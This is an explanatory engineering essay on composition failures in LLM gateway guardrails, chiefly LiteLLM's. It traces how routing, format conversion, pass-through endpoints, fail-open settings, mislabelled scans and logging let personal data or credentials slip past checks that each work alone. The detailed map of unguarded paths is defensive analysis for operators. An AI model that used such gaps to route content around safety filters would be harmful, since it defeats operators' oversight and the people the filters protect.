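# How Safety Properties Are Lost When AI Middleware Components Are Combined

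## LLM gateways, guardrails and how correct parts can make a faulty whole

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between applications and the providers that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each provider has its own message format, prices and limits. A gateway gives applications one interface to all of them and handles work that each application would otherwise have to do itself. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, controls who may call which model, tracks spending, reroutes requests when a provider has problems, filters content and keeps logs. OpenRouter, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey are similar products.

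Many gateways also run guardrails, which are checks that inspect a request, a reply or a tool call (a model's request to run another program) and allow, change or block it. Developers can test a guardrail on its own by feeding it texts and checking its verdicts. A composition failure occurs when every component meets its own specification but the system still breaches a property that one of them was there to protect. For example, a guardrail may catch every email address in the text it inspects, but addresses can still reach an outside company because some requests never pass through the guardrail.

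The gateway is an obvious place for such checks. Wang and Tian (2026) point out in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that the encrypted connection from the application usually ends there, so the gateway handles prompts, tool calls, credentials and replies in readable form. They worry about operators who cheat, for instance by secretly substituting a cheaper model, but a composition failure can happen even when the operator is honest.

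### One request, from key to log

Suppose a company lets its staff use a chatbot but forbids sending customers' email addresses to the outside provider. An employee asks the chatbot to write a reminder to ana@example.com about an unpaid invoice. LiteLLM's documentation is detailed enough to trace most of that request's path through its gateway. Other gateways may order the steps differently.

The request carries a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issues to a user, team or project. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks for the key in a cache, queries its database only if the cache has no copy, and checks the key against a budget. A rate limiter then counts requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. These steps can reject the request but don't change its wording.

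Format conversion comes next and happens more than once. A format converter is code that translates a request or reply from one provider's message format into another's. Before the guardrail runs, the gateway extracts the texts, images and tool definitions from the application's format. After routing, it builds the message in the format that the chosen provider accepts. A converter reads the whole request and may rewrite all of its form, but its developers intend it to preserve the meaning. Conversion sometimes changes the content too. If a provider does not accept links to images, LiteLLM downloads the image, up to 50 megabytes, and sends the image itself. A guardrail that ran earlier may have received only the link.

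The input guardrail runs at a hook, a fixed point in the handling of a request where the gateway runs added code. Through LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, an interface for guardrails that other firms host, the gateway sends the guardrail the texts it has extracted from the request. The guardrail returns one of three actions: block the request, leave it unchanged, or go ahead with the altered texts that it returns. Because the guardrail has only a copy of the texts, other code in the gateway has to apply that action to the request. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Guardrails* would be enough for the company's rule. It sets Presidio, an open-source detector of personal data, to mask email addresses detected with a confidence of at least 0.6, so Ana's address becomes a placeholder.

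A router now chooses where to send the request. LiteLLM groups deployments (separately reachable copies of a model) under one model name, and its router uses that name and the state of the deployments to spread the load among them. If the provider call fails, the router can retry it on another deployment in the same group or use a fallback, which sends the failed request to another model or provider. In LiteLLM's code, the fallback function wraps the retry function, which wraps the call, so one employee's question can produce several provider calls, possibly in different formats. Whether the input guardrail runs once or before each call depends on where its hook sits relative to those wrappers.

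The reply passes through a converter to an output guardrail, which can mask or withhold it. LiteLLM writes the logs in background tasks after sending the reply. A logger doesn't change the conversation, but it makes another copy of it. If it copies the request as it first arrived, the log contains Ana's address even though the provider never received it.

How much a guardrail can do along this route depends on its mode, the setting that ties it to a hook. The *Guardrails* page and LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describe four modes.

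| Mode | When the guardrail runs | Can it change the text? | What can it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre_call | Before the provider call | Yes, the request | The request, before it leaves |
| during_call | Alongside the provider call | Not reliably | The reply to the user |
| post_call | After the provider call | Yes, the reply | The reply, unless it has already streamed to the user |
| logging_only | After the call has finished | No | Nothing; it records a verdict |

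### One guardrail's specification and the property of the whole

The masking guardrail is specified to return any text it receives unchanged, except for a placeholder in place of each email address. Its developers can check this with a long list of texts. The company's rule concerns what arrives at the provider, in a message that the guardrail does not send. It covers every request by every route, including retries and calls made while some component is down. Because the rule covers everything the system does, it is a safety property of the whole system, and tests of the guardrail alone cannot establish it, however many texts they include.

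Let *v* stand for what the guardrail inspects and *e* for what takes effect, which in this case is the message that the provider receives. The guardrail's developers promise that

the guardrail blocks every bad *v*,

where masking counts as blocking the original text. The company wants to conclude that

no bad *e* takes effect.

The conclusion follows under three further conditions:

- *Coverage*: every path on which an *e* can take effect runs through the guardrail.
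- *Visibility*: whenever *e* is bad, *v* shows whatever makes it bad.
- *Control*: the verdict on *v* governs what the system then executes.

Suppose a bad *e* is about to take effect. By coverage, the guardrail has inspected some *v* on the way. By visibility, that *v* is also bad. The guardrail therefore blocks *v*, as promised, and by control, *e* does not take effect. If any one of these conditions fails, the argument fails at that step, even though the promise about *v* is still true.

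These conditions help explain faults but are not an industry standard, and a real fault will often fit two of them at once. They also exclude errors in the guardrail itself. If Presidio fails to recognise an unusual address, the guarantee about *v* was false from the start, and the fault is an ordinary defect in one component.

A guardrail can miss requests sent through a pass-through route, a gateway endpoint that forwards requests to the provider in the provider's own format. If the masking hook runs only on the gateway's main chat endpoint, a developer who uses the pass-through route to reach a new provider feature sends Ana's address out unmasked. Ordinary settings can also leave requests unchecked. LiteLLM runs a guardrail on every request if an administrator has marked it as on by default; otherwise someone has to select it, for example in the request or in a key's settings. Another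 option limits a guardrail to either streamed or non-streamed requests, so it doesn't check the other kind.

Visibility fails when the guardrail runs but doesn't scan the part of the message that contains the address. The chatbot may have put Ana's customer record into the system message, the standing instructions that an application places ahead of the conversation, or a tool may have fetched it. LiteLLM has settings that exclude system messages and tool results from the scan while still sending them to the model. Excluding system messages can be reasonable, because some desktop applications send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict filter against prompt attacks can block it even when the user's own text is harmless. But this setting can also be applied globally. An administrator who does so to stop the attack filter from blocking harmless requests also hides system messages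 from the masking guardrail, unless that guardrail's own setting overrides the global one.

Control is the easiest of the three to overlook, because everything appears to run. To save time, a gateway can start the guardrail and the provider call together. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that in this mode a guardrail's edits "may not land before the request leaves", so even a correct mask can come too late. Blocking instead of masking doesn't uphold the company's rule either. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* explains that when a parallel check finds a violation, the user doesn't get the reply, but the model call already under way is not cancelled. The employee sees an error message, and the provider has Ana's address. The same configuration would have upheld a rule that users must never see an unsafe reply. The choice of *e* therefore matters, because a verdict can control one effect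 but not another.

The same documentation describes a smaller trap in how LiteLLM handles a guardrail's edits. A guardrail can edit the list of extracted texts in place, and LiteLLM applies those edits to the request. The guardrail also receives the full messages in a second list, but LiteLLM ignores in-place edits to that list and applies changes only if the guardrail returns a new one. If a guardrail masks every address in the messages but returns the same list object, the addresses remain unmasked in the request.

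### Failing open and failing closed

The guardrail may crash, time out or return something unreadable, so the gateway needs a rule for requests that have no verdict. A system fails closed if it refuses such requests and fails open if it lets them through.

LiteLLM's interface for external guardrails has two settings for handling guardrail failures. One applies when the gateway cannot reach the guardrail, for example because of a network error or timeout. The other applies to any error, including a malformed response. Both fail closed by default. LiteLLM warns, in a box headed "danger", that relaxing the broader setting causes a "complete bypass on failure". The gateway still blocks a request if it receives a clear verdict to block, but after any error it lets the request through as if no guardrail were configured. It logs bypasses at the highest severity so that someone can count them.

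Companies do have reasons to fail open. If the system fails closed, a guardrail outage also takes down the chatbot, and an error in the output check discards an answer that the model has already produced. LiteLLM's developers advise failing open only where availability matters more than security. A compromise is to retry the check up to five times, with a full timeout for each attempt. With a five-second timeout, the six attempts could keep the user waiting thirty seconds. If a company fails open, the rule protecting Ana's address holds only while the guardrail is working, which is also when most people test it.

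A gateway that fails closed refuses a request only when it detects an error, and a guardrail that was never called produces none. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the underlying reason in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A guardrail that searches for bad content is the second kind of mechanism, whatever its error settings.

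### Complete mediation, feature interaction and architectural mismatch

The same 1975 paper contains the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For guardrails, this means checking every action that a policy covers before the action takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. A gateway's retries and fallbacks are forms of recovery, so the principle covers them too. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a change of authority must then reach every remembered copy. LiteLLM's cache of virtual keys is such a design, and so is any gateway that reuses a guardrail's verdict from a first attempt on a second. Complete mediation corresponds most closely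 to coverage, and does not ensure that the check on each path reads the right thing.

Telephone engineers also ran into the composition problem when computer-controlled switches made it possible to sell customers extra features. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) describes the resulting systems as a base plus a series of features, each an increment of functionality with its own purpose. A feature interaction is behaviour that emerges from the combination and could not easily be deduced from the individual features. The standard example is call forwarding and call waiting, which handle a call to a busy line in conflicting ways. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) repeats this example in a discussion of combining machine-learning models.

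Order alone can cause an interaction. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) describes a customer who subscribes to do-not-disturb and call logging. Both features work if logging comes first, but if do-not-disturb comes first, the blocked call never reaches the log. Order also determines the result in a chain of guardrails when one would block a text and another would mask it. LiteLLM notes that editing a guardrail "no longer reorders" their execution, so evidently a change to a guardrail's description could once have altered the outcome.

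An example with email is even closer to Ana's case. *Encrypt* and *Forward* are two optional features of a mail program, and each works correctly without the other. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) describes how, together, they can forward an encrypted message in plain text. This breaks the rule that mail that arrives encrypted must not go out in plain text. The rule does not mention forwarding, and it should not have to, because the developers of *Encrypt* cannot know every feature that someone will later add. Detecting interactions from such local specifications was an open problem when the paper appeared. *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (2020) counts seven optional features in a similar mail system. These form 21 pairs, of which ten interact in unwanted ways, and *Encrypt* is in five of the ten. This is a small teaching example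 and not an estimate for gateways, but it shows how quickly pairs come to outnumber features.

In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) looked for the cause in developers' assumptions. They were building Aesop, a generator of software design tools, from four existing components: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting events between tools and a generator for remote procedure calls. All four came with source code and had been used in several projects. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it ran slowly.

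Garlan and colleagues concluded that each piece was built on assumptions about the system around it, almost never written down, and that these assumptions conflicted. Three of the four pieces had their own main loop for handling events, and the loops were incompatible. The database treated any two tools working at once as a conflict and locked one of them out, although Aesop's tools were meant to cooperate. The researchers sorted the assumptions into four groups: those about components, the connections between them, the overall structure and the process of construction. Their first remedy was to make the assumptions explicit, an idea that contracts between components take further. They added that documentation would let designers find mismatches earlier but would not eliminate them. In 2009 the same three researchers revisited the problem in *Architectural Mismatch: Why Reuse is Still So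 Hard* and judged it still important.

Guardrail mismatches can be harder to notice than Aesop's, which stopped the program from building or made it take minutes to save a diagram. If a masking guardrail is designed to receive the whole message but the gateway's developers assume that the latest user text is enough, the chatbot still works well and quickly, even though masking of the whole message is no longer guaranteed.

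### What a 2026 survey found about combined defences

LLM security research has begun to treat the combination of defences as a problem in its own right. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists compositional guarantees first among its open problems and states that "Current defenses rarely compose." It discusses four defences that may each work well alone: a detector for prompt injection (text that smuggles in instructions), a filter on retrieved documents, a safety classifier and a tool schema, which fixes the form a tool call may take. In the survey's example, a malicious document influences what the system retrieves, biases a summary, triggers a tool call and finally hides the evidence in a generated report. Tests that score one exchange at a time are poorly suited to catching this kind of attack.

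The example is an illustration. The survey reports no measurement of how often deployed defences fail in combination, so "rarely" is Natanzi and Tang's reading of the field. The example also centres on an adversary and a model. Natanzi and Tang see the main difficulty as guaranteeing anything about an application whose planner is nondeterministic and whose inputs include hostile language. Ana's case involves neither. A route without a hook, or a mask that arrives late, is a fault in conventional code, which engineers can reproduce and repair. The two kinds of failure do share a structure, as the survey's remarks on privacy show. An access policy on retrieval does not protect secrets that someone has put directly into a system prompt, so evaluators should treat privacy as an end-to-end property of the whole stack.

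For practitioners, the paper recommends defence in depth, with deterministic controls such as narrow permissions and fixed schemas wherever a rule can be written outside the model. It also recommends that researchers evaluate combinations of defences. These recommendations are in some tension, because adding layers gives more chances to catch a bad request, provided the layers do not all miss the same ones, but also creates more places where one layer can rewrite what another has already approved.

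Security vendors tend to respond by proposing consolidation. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), who work for the security vendor NeuralTrust, describe existing prompt filters, masking layers and guardrails as fragmented and propose a single enforcement point for all traffic. Their design addresses coverage well, provided every application routes its traffic through the firewall. They assume control, since one of their premises is that the firewall has the authority to block, redact or cut off a stream. Visibility depends on where the firewall is placed. One position they suggest is in front of the application, where the firewall reads what the employee types, but the application can still add Ana's record to the prompt afterwards.

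## LiteLLM: guardrails that were configured but not applied

LiteLLM's public bug reports, release notes and pull requests (proposed code changes) describe five ways an operator could set up a guardrail without getting the intended protection. Four were bugs, which the developers have since at least partly fixed. The fifth is still the default behavior in late 2026. Guardrails do not run on pass-through routes until someone turns them on.

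A bug report or release note shows that a fault existed in certain versions under certain settings, but not how many companies used those settings or whether anything harmful got through. LiteLLM's public bug tracker also makes it easier to criticise than a gateway whose developers keep theirs private.

LiteLLM connects guardrails in two ways, which matters for several of the faults. Presidio, Amazon's Bedrock guardrails and some others use a "unified" path, where a translation layer extracts the text from each message format and passes it to the guardrail. Others, such as Lasso, AIM and Azure Content Safety, attach directly to a hook and work on the raw request. A bug on one path may not affect the other, so two companies running the same version of LiteLLM may have quite different exposure, depending on which guardrails they use.

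### Text in a format the guardrail did not read

Suppose the company that wants to keep Ana's address from the provider uses Lakera v2, LiteLLM's connection to the security firm Lakera's guardrail service. The administrator sets it to run before each provider call and block personal data. The guardrail works on Chat Completions, the OpenAI message format that most gateways treat as standard. Then a developer moves the chatbot to OpenAI's newer Responses API.

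A Chat Completions request keeps its text in a list called *messages*. A Responses request keeps it in *input*, which can be a plain string or a list of typed items, and in *instructions*, a separate field for the developer's standing directions. Lakera v2 and several other integrations relied on shared helper functions to find the text, and those functions did not recognise the typed items. Guardrails on the Responses endpoint were therefore "scanning an empty payload" (LiteLLM *v1.91.3*). Lakera's service could correctly report that the empty payload contained no email address, and the request would still go to the provider with the address in it.

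LiteLLM *v1.90.4* includes the fix, pull request 32542. The helpers now read three kinds of text part (*text*, *input_text* and *output_text*) and three kinds of item (*message*, *function_call* and *function_call_output*). Requests can contain output text because applications usually send the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, with each new question. A *function_call* item records the model's call to a tool, and a *function_call_output* item holds the result. If a tool had looked up Ana's customer record, her address would be in the *function_call_output* item.

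The repair covered AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's enterprise secret detection; Presidio is not listed. All eight integrations had missed the same text because they shared the same helpers, and one change fixed them all. LiteLLM describes the change as restoring coverage, which implies that an earlier version had it, but neither release note identifies the change that removed it.

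LiteLLM maintains several release lines at once, and the 1.91 line received the fix only in 1.91.3. An operator who upgraded from 1.90.4 to 1.91.2 would therefore have lost the fix. Checking that a gateway runs "version 1.90.4 or later" is not enough to establish that it is safe.

Without such helpers, developers would have to write every guardrail once for each format. In *feat: apply guardrail to anthropic endpoint*, draft pull request 15459, the contributor uc4w6c (2025) proposed another way to avoid this for Anthropic's Messages format. The gateway would convert the Anthropic request to Chat Completions, run the guardrails, convert the result back and call the provider. The reply would make the same round trip before reaching the user. uc4w6c wanted an organisation to be able to apply an existing guardrail for tool permissions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

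In symbols, let *x* be the request, *c* the conversion to chat format, *g* the guardrail and *b* the conversion back. The provider receives

*b*(*g*(*c*(*x*))).

If *c* drops a piece of text, the guardrail never inspects it, but the provider never receives it either, because the gateway builds the outgoing message from the converted copy. Users notice the loss because it damages the conversation. uc4w6c's draft had a similarly visible bug that left streamed replies empty, and the contributor asked the maintainers to help find the cause.

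LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints*, documentation from late 2026, instead tells developers to write one handler for each format. The handler copies the texts out of the request into a flat list, records where each came from, sends the whole list to the guardrail in one call and writes the returned texts back into their original positions. Keeping the original request in place avoids the losses of a full conversion and back, and the guardrail still gets the whole conversation. But if the handler overlooks a piece of text, that text goes to the provider unchecked and the chatbot keeps working normally.

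The guide's sample code returns the request unchanged if it finds no *messages* field, and it calls the guardrail only if it has extracted some text. A request that was never checked is therefore treated the same as one that was checked and found safe. A comment in the code reminds developers to adapt the field name to their own format, and the guide asks for thorough tests. Its sample test sends the single word "Hello" as a plain string and looks for a marker that a dummy guardrail adds, so a handler that ignores every other type of content would pass.

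The sample code writes texts back by their order in the list, so it also assumes that the guardrail returns every text in the original order. If the guardrail returns a shorter list, the remaining texts stay unedited, and if it drops an item from the middle, every later text goes into the wrong place.

LiteLLM's Bedrock integration is stricter with attachments. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* lists the types that Amazon's service cannot scan, including PDFs, audio, video and images supplied as links. By default, the gateway refuses a request that contains one of these and names the type. An operator has to change a setting to let such attachments through unscanned. If the text helpers had treated unfamiliar item types the same way, the move to the Responses API would have produced errors on the first day.

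The repair left some gaps in Lakera v2's coverage. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* records a field-by-field check on version 1.110.3, about twenty minor releases after the repair. In Responses requests, screening before the call covered plain-string input and *input_text* blocks. The integration also sends the *instructions* field to Lakera, but a test request with flagged text only in that field still reached the provider, so LiteLLM describes blocking on that field alone as unverified. The output check reads the assistant's text only in non-streaming Chat Completions replies. It does not cover replies in the Responses or Anthropic Messages formats, so a company that moved its chatbot to the Responses API would get no inspection of replies from Lakera v2.

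### A reply labelled as a prompt

A guardrail can receive a complete message and still apply the wrong rules to it. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers, offers guardrails through an interface called ApplyGuardrail. The caller labels the text it sends as INPUT for a user's prompt or OUTPUT for a model's reply. The label matters because customers can set different rules for each. The integration company MuleSoft, whose own gateway policy uses the same service, notes that customers can give prompts and replies different filter strengths.

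A customer-service bot, for example, may need to accept a caller's name in a question but should not disclose other people's names in an answer. An operator could write a Bedrock policy that acts on names only in output, then configure LiteLLM to run the guardrail after the provider call.

On the affected path, the policy took no action. In *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, the contributor shivamrawat1 traced the cause to one argument in the integration's code. The caller passed *apply_guardrail* a value indicating whether the text was a request or a response, but the function sent INPUT to Amazon in both cases. Bedrock therefore applied the operator's input rules to the model's reply and did not apply the rules reserved for output. Pull request 26144 makes the function send OUTPUT when the text is a response.

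The mistake may come from the function's original purpose. An earlier pull request to LiteLLM had added *apply_guardrail* to the Bedrock integration so that users could test a guardrail on a piece of text without calling a model. A fixed INPUT label was a reasonable simplification for such tests, but it became an error once the gateway used the same function on real replies. Garlan and colleagues had similar trouble with the reused parts of Aesop.

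By December 2026, LiteLLM's guide, which covers features up to version 1.112.0, documented scanning model replies under the correct label, OUTPUT. Bedrock can also check whether an answer is grounded, meaning supported by a reference text, but it needs the reference text and the user's question as well as the answer. By default, LiteLLM sends only the answer, so, in the guide's words, "a grounding policy never blocks anything". For the check to work, an operator has to turn on another setting, which sends the system prompt as the reference and the latest user message as the question.

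The default has a practical basis, since each grounding scan costs money and Bedrock rejects questions longer than about 1,000 characters. The guide documents it clearly, but an operator who creates the policy in Amazon's console without reading the guide, points LiteLLM at it and sees successful scans in the log gets no warning.

Tool calls are another gap that LiteLLM has partly closed. Bedrock's interface has no content type for them, so by default the integration checks message text and tool results, but not the arguments a model passes to a tool or the descriptions of available tools. Version 1.112.0 added two settings, both off by default, that send these to Bedrock as ordinary text. If the chatbot puts Ana's address into the arguments of an email tool, a Bedrock guardrail with the default settings does not inspect it there.

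### A guardrail missing from the list

Administrators with LiteLLM's enterprise licence can attach a guardrail to a particular model. LiteLLM suggests this for a company that runs one model on its own machines and uses another hosted by a provider. Personal data can go to the company's own model, so the guardrail only needs to stop it from reaching the hosted one. This setting is attractive for Ana's company because the rule applies only to outside providers.

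According to issue 18363, guardrails attached in this way, through the dashboard or the configuration file, did not take effect. Each request's metadata lists the guardrails that should run on that request. When the request reaches a hook, *should_run_guardrail* checks whether the guardrail's name is on the list. A separate function copies the names of model-level guardrails from the model's settings onto the list. If the copying happens after the hook, or the request takes a path that never calls the copying function, the name is missing and *should_run_guardrail* returns false. The gateway then skips the guardrail without raising an error, as though the administrator had never selected it.

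This mistake is easy to make because the gateway runs the input hook before the router selects a deployment, but model-level guardrails are attached to deployments. The gateway therefore has to determine which guardrails apply before the router has selected the exact deployment.

Pull request 18895 first addressed the path before the provider call. In March 2026, *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (michelligabriele, 2026) showed that replies had a similar problem. The hook for streamed replies called the copying function, but the hook for replies that arrive in one piece did not, so a model-level guardrail set to inspect replies ran only on streamed ones.

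Testing could easily miss this failure. An administrator who tries the guardrail in a chat window will often get a streamed reply, which is checked. Naming the guardrail explicitly in a test request also triggers the check, because it adds the name to the list by hand. A nightly job that drafts invoice reminders would probably request non-streamed replies, which would go unchecked. LiteLLM's own sample configuration for model-level guardrails attaches a text-moderation check to one model and sets it to run after the call, the combination that failed for non-streamed replies.

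In pull request 23774, michelligabriele fixed the problem with five lines of code modeled on the existing streaming hook. Eight unit tests cover the copying function, and two integration tests check that a model-level guardrail runs on an ordinary reply and that an unrelated one does not. A maintainer merged the change on 18 March 2026, and the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.83.3-stable* list it among the guardrail fixes.

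Work on the input side continued in LiteLLM's *v1.87.4*, which lists a single pre-call hook for model-level guardrails among its "guardrail correctness fixes". Another pull request, number 29654, gives the required order in its title, which appears in a CodSpeed performance report: *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook*. By late 2026, LiteLLM's documentation did not restrict model-level guardrails to particular hooks. For a company that relies on these guardrails to check requests, version 1.87.4 is a safer minimum than 1.83.3.

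One bug report led to several repairs because the developers had to apply the rule "copy the names before you consult the list" separately at every hook. The two integration tests cover only the hook they exercise, so anyone adding a hook for a new kind of reply would have to remember the rule.

### A route where guardrails are off by default

LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* uses a reranking service from the AI company Cohere as an example of a pass-through route. The service takes a query and a list of documents and sorts the documents by relevance. The administrator defines an address on the gateway, and LiteLLM forwards whatever arrives there to Cohere.

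If the administrator lists no guardrails in the settings for such an address, a request to it "skips the guardrail flow entirely", even if the administrator has assigned guardrails to the organisation, the team or the key. If the settings list at least one guardrail, the gateway runs the organisation's, the team's and the key's guardrails along with those listed.

Ana's company might have assigned its masking guardrail to every employee's key months ago. A developer now creates a reranking route and sends customer records through it to find the ones about unpaid invoices. The request uses the same key and gateway, but the guardrail is never called, so Ana's address goes to Cohere unmasked. Both LiteLLM and the guardrail behave as documented.

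Leaving guardrails off by default on pass-through routes is defensible, because the gateway may have no handler that understands the provider's own format. But according to LiteLLM's general guide, a guardrail marked as on by default runs on every request, so someone who hasn't also read the pass-through guide has good reason to expect guardrails to run on those routes. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also counts against leaving them off.

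An enabled guardrail inspects only the text that LiteLLM sends it. By default, LiteLLM converts the whole request or reply to text and sends all of it, which is thorough but clumsy. Administrators can instead name particular fields. In one of LiteLLM's examples, the guardrail receives only the query. That may suit a filter against prompt injection, but it is the wrong choice for the company's rule, because Ana's record is among the documents. A list of fields can also become incomplete if the provider later changes its format, and the gateway cannot detect this.

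According to LiteLLM's documentation, once an administrator has enabled guardrails, the gateway checks outputs as well as inputs on these routes. It checks the provider's reply before returning it, and the check can be limited to chosen fields, as it can for inputs. The documentation describes the intended behaviour but doesn't prove that every release worked this way, so a company that depends on output checks should test them on each route and version it uses.

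LiteLLM's built-in routes to particular providers have their own limits. For Bedrock, LiteLLM checks text and attachments on the route that uses Amazon's Converse format, but it does not check attachments on the older *invoke* route. If the same Bedrock guardrail were enabled on both, an unscannable PDF would be refused on the Converse route but not on the *invoke* route.

### Credentials in the guardrail's own records

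The logging fault ran in the opposite direction from the others. Here the guardrail did run, and running it caused the exposure.

While LiteLLM handles a request, it keeps the request's headers in memory, including the Authorization header, which contains the caller's API key or another credential. It also logs each guardrail's result for administrators to review. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (18 March 2026), the code that prepared these results for logging did not remove internal request data. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request object instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM logged the headers in plain text.

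The credentials were exposed only if a custom guardrail returned the full object or something else containing the headers, LiteLLM logged the guardrail's result as it does by default, and someone had access to the logs. The credentials could appear in the spending logs that administrators view in the dashboard and in OpenTelemetry traces, which are records in a common monitoring format that many companies send to a separate system. More people often have access to such systems than to the gateway, because engineers from many teams use them to find out why something is slow.

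LiteLLM rated the bug's severity as high and listed its duration as unknown. The bug might have let someone entitled to read traces copy a colleague's key and use it, but it did not let anyone bypass authentication or directly reach another customer's data.

No component's role was obviously wrong. The custom guardrail could have judged the content correctly, and the logger recorded the result it was given. But no step between them removed sensitive data such as credentials before it was logged, and a guardrail designed to detect email addresses would not be expected to cover credentials. Operators who had never added a custom guardrail were not exposed to this leak, so adding a check can introduce a new risk.

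Version 1.82.3 fixed the logging path. Upgrading does not change old records, so LiteLLM also told affected operators to check which logs and traces they had kept, replace any credentials that might be in them and restrict access to monitoring systems. Version 1.83.3 added broader hardening, with better redaction of credentials and no logging of raw authentication values.

By late 2026, callers too could see guardrail records, by asking LiteLLM to return them with the model's reply. The gateway replaces matched words, snippets and patterns in those records with a redaction marker, so that a record of masking Ana's address does not reveal the address.

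### What a table of endpoints can promise

Operators could avoid some of these surprises if gateway documentation stated plainly where guardrails run. Portkey, now called Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, does this in *Supported Endpoints & Capabilities*, which has a table of the endpoints with guardrails, divided into input and output, and a list of those without any. LiteLLM's check of Lakera v2 on version 1.110.3 can be compared with that page only roughly, because the check covers one integration and the page covers Portkey's guardrails in general.

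| Endpoint | LiteLLM with Lakera v2: request | LiteLLM with Lakera v2: reply | Portkey: request | Portkey: reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | User message text | Assistant text, unless streamed | Yes | Yes |
| Responses | Plain-string input and *input_text* blocks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Messages | User text, but not the top-level system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings | Text input | No | Yes | No text to check |
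| Moderations | Plain-string input | No | No | No |
| Speech generation | Text to be spoken | No | No | No |
| Image generation | Prompt | No | No | No |

Portkey also runs no guardrails on its endpoints for files, batches, fine-tuning and OpenAI's Assistants API. The gap is especially important for batches, which contain many ordinary prompts submitted together for later processing. If a company masks addresses in live chat and then sends a month's conversations through the batch endpoint for analysis, Portkey runs no guardrails on those conversations.

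A "yes" in Portkey's table also means only that a guardrail can run on the endpoint. Whether it can stop anything depends on two further settings. By default, Portkey runs guardrails asynchronously, in parallel with the model call, and only logs the results. The operator has to switch a guardrail to synchronous mode before it can block or modify anything. Even then, if the reply is streamed, the guardrail checks it only after the user has received it.

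Portkey's input guardrails also inspect less than the table suggests. They check only the text of the last message in a request, so they miss images. In a chat, the guardrails check each message when it first arrives, but any masking applied then does not carry over to later requests. Suppose the employee mentions Ana's address in the first message and the gateway masks it before forwarding the request. The application still has the original wording, and it resends the whole conversation with the second question. The address is now in an earlier message, which the guardrail does not inspect, so it reaches the provider unmasked.

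LiteLLM's developers evidently considered this problem when they built a similar optimization for Bedrock. Their option to scan only new messages stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each text that has passed and skips matching texts on later turns. LiteLLM recommends the option only for guardrails that block, and uses the regular path for masking guardrails so that the gateway can redact the history each time. It also advises a full scan when a policy has to judge new text together with earlier text, since messages that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

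The stored fingerprints let LiteLLM reuse earlier guardrail decisions, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of. LiteLLM stores them under the guardrail's name and the conversation's identifier and keeps them for 24 hours by default. If an administrator tightens the policy without renaming the guardrail, text that passed under the old rules may not be checked against the new ones until the record expires.

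Documentation of guardrail coverage also has to be updated as the product changes. In an October 2026 revision, Portkey added a "Decisions" endpoint, which lets an application submit content and request a judgement in a fixed form. Guardrails there inspect the content to be judged but never the questions and criteria, which Portkey treats as the operator's own instructions. This is sensible as long as developers keep customer data out of the criteria. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, Cloudflare's gateway first detects what type of model an application is calling, and if it cannot tell, it checks the prompt but not the reply. Replies from a new model that the gateway fails to recognise could therefore go unchecked, even though the guardrail has not changed.

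Pages like these are the kind of documentation that Garlan and colleagues asked for. An administrator can compare them with the routes the company has opened. LiteLLM's table names the version, mode and integration that its developers tested, which makes it easier to check and harder to misread than a bare tick. It also includes a result unfavorable to the product.

### Finding out whether a guardrail ran

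The faults produced no errors, so operators needed some other sign that a check was missing. LiteLLM adds a header to its replies listing the guardrails it applied, and its optional guardrail records contain an empty list if none ran. Either would probably have exposed the missing model-level guardrail if someone had compared the list with the configuration. Both would be much less useful against the format and direction faults, because the gateway did call the guardrail in those cases. The guardrail returned a valid verdict, but on an empty payload or under the wrong label, so a record of success would have been accurate.

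LiteLLM has also started to reject some settings that cannot work. Since version 1.111.0, saving a key, team, user or project with a nonexistent guardrail name produces an error, so misspellings are caught immediately. Names that were already stored are exempt, so an administrator can still edit a key that refers to a guardrail that has since been deleted. The gateway also will not load a Bedrock guardrail that is configured to scan tool calls in a mode that never scans them.

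Other settings still fail quietly. Lakera v2 has an advisory option, which adds a warning to the prompt and leaves the model to decide whether a flagged message is a problem. LiteLLM accepts this option even for a guardrail that runs alongside the provider call, when it is too late to change the prompt. Messages flagged for reasons other than personal data therefore go through unchanged, with a warning in the log. Fiddler, a company whose guardrails work with LiteLLM, tells customers to use LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later because earlier versions accept its setting for handling guardrail errors but ignore it.

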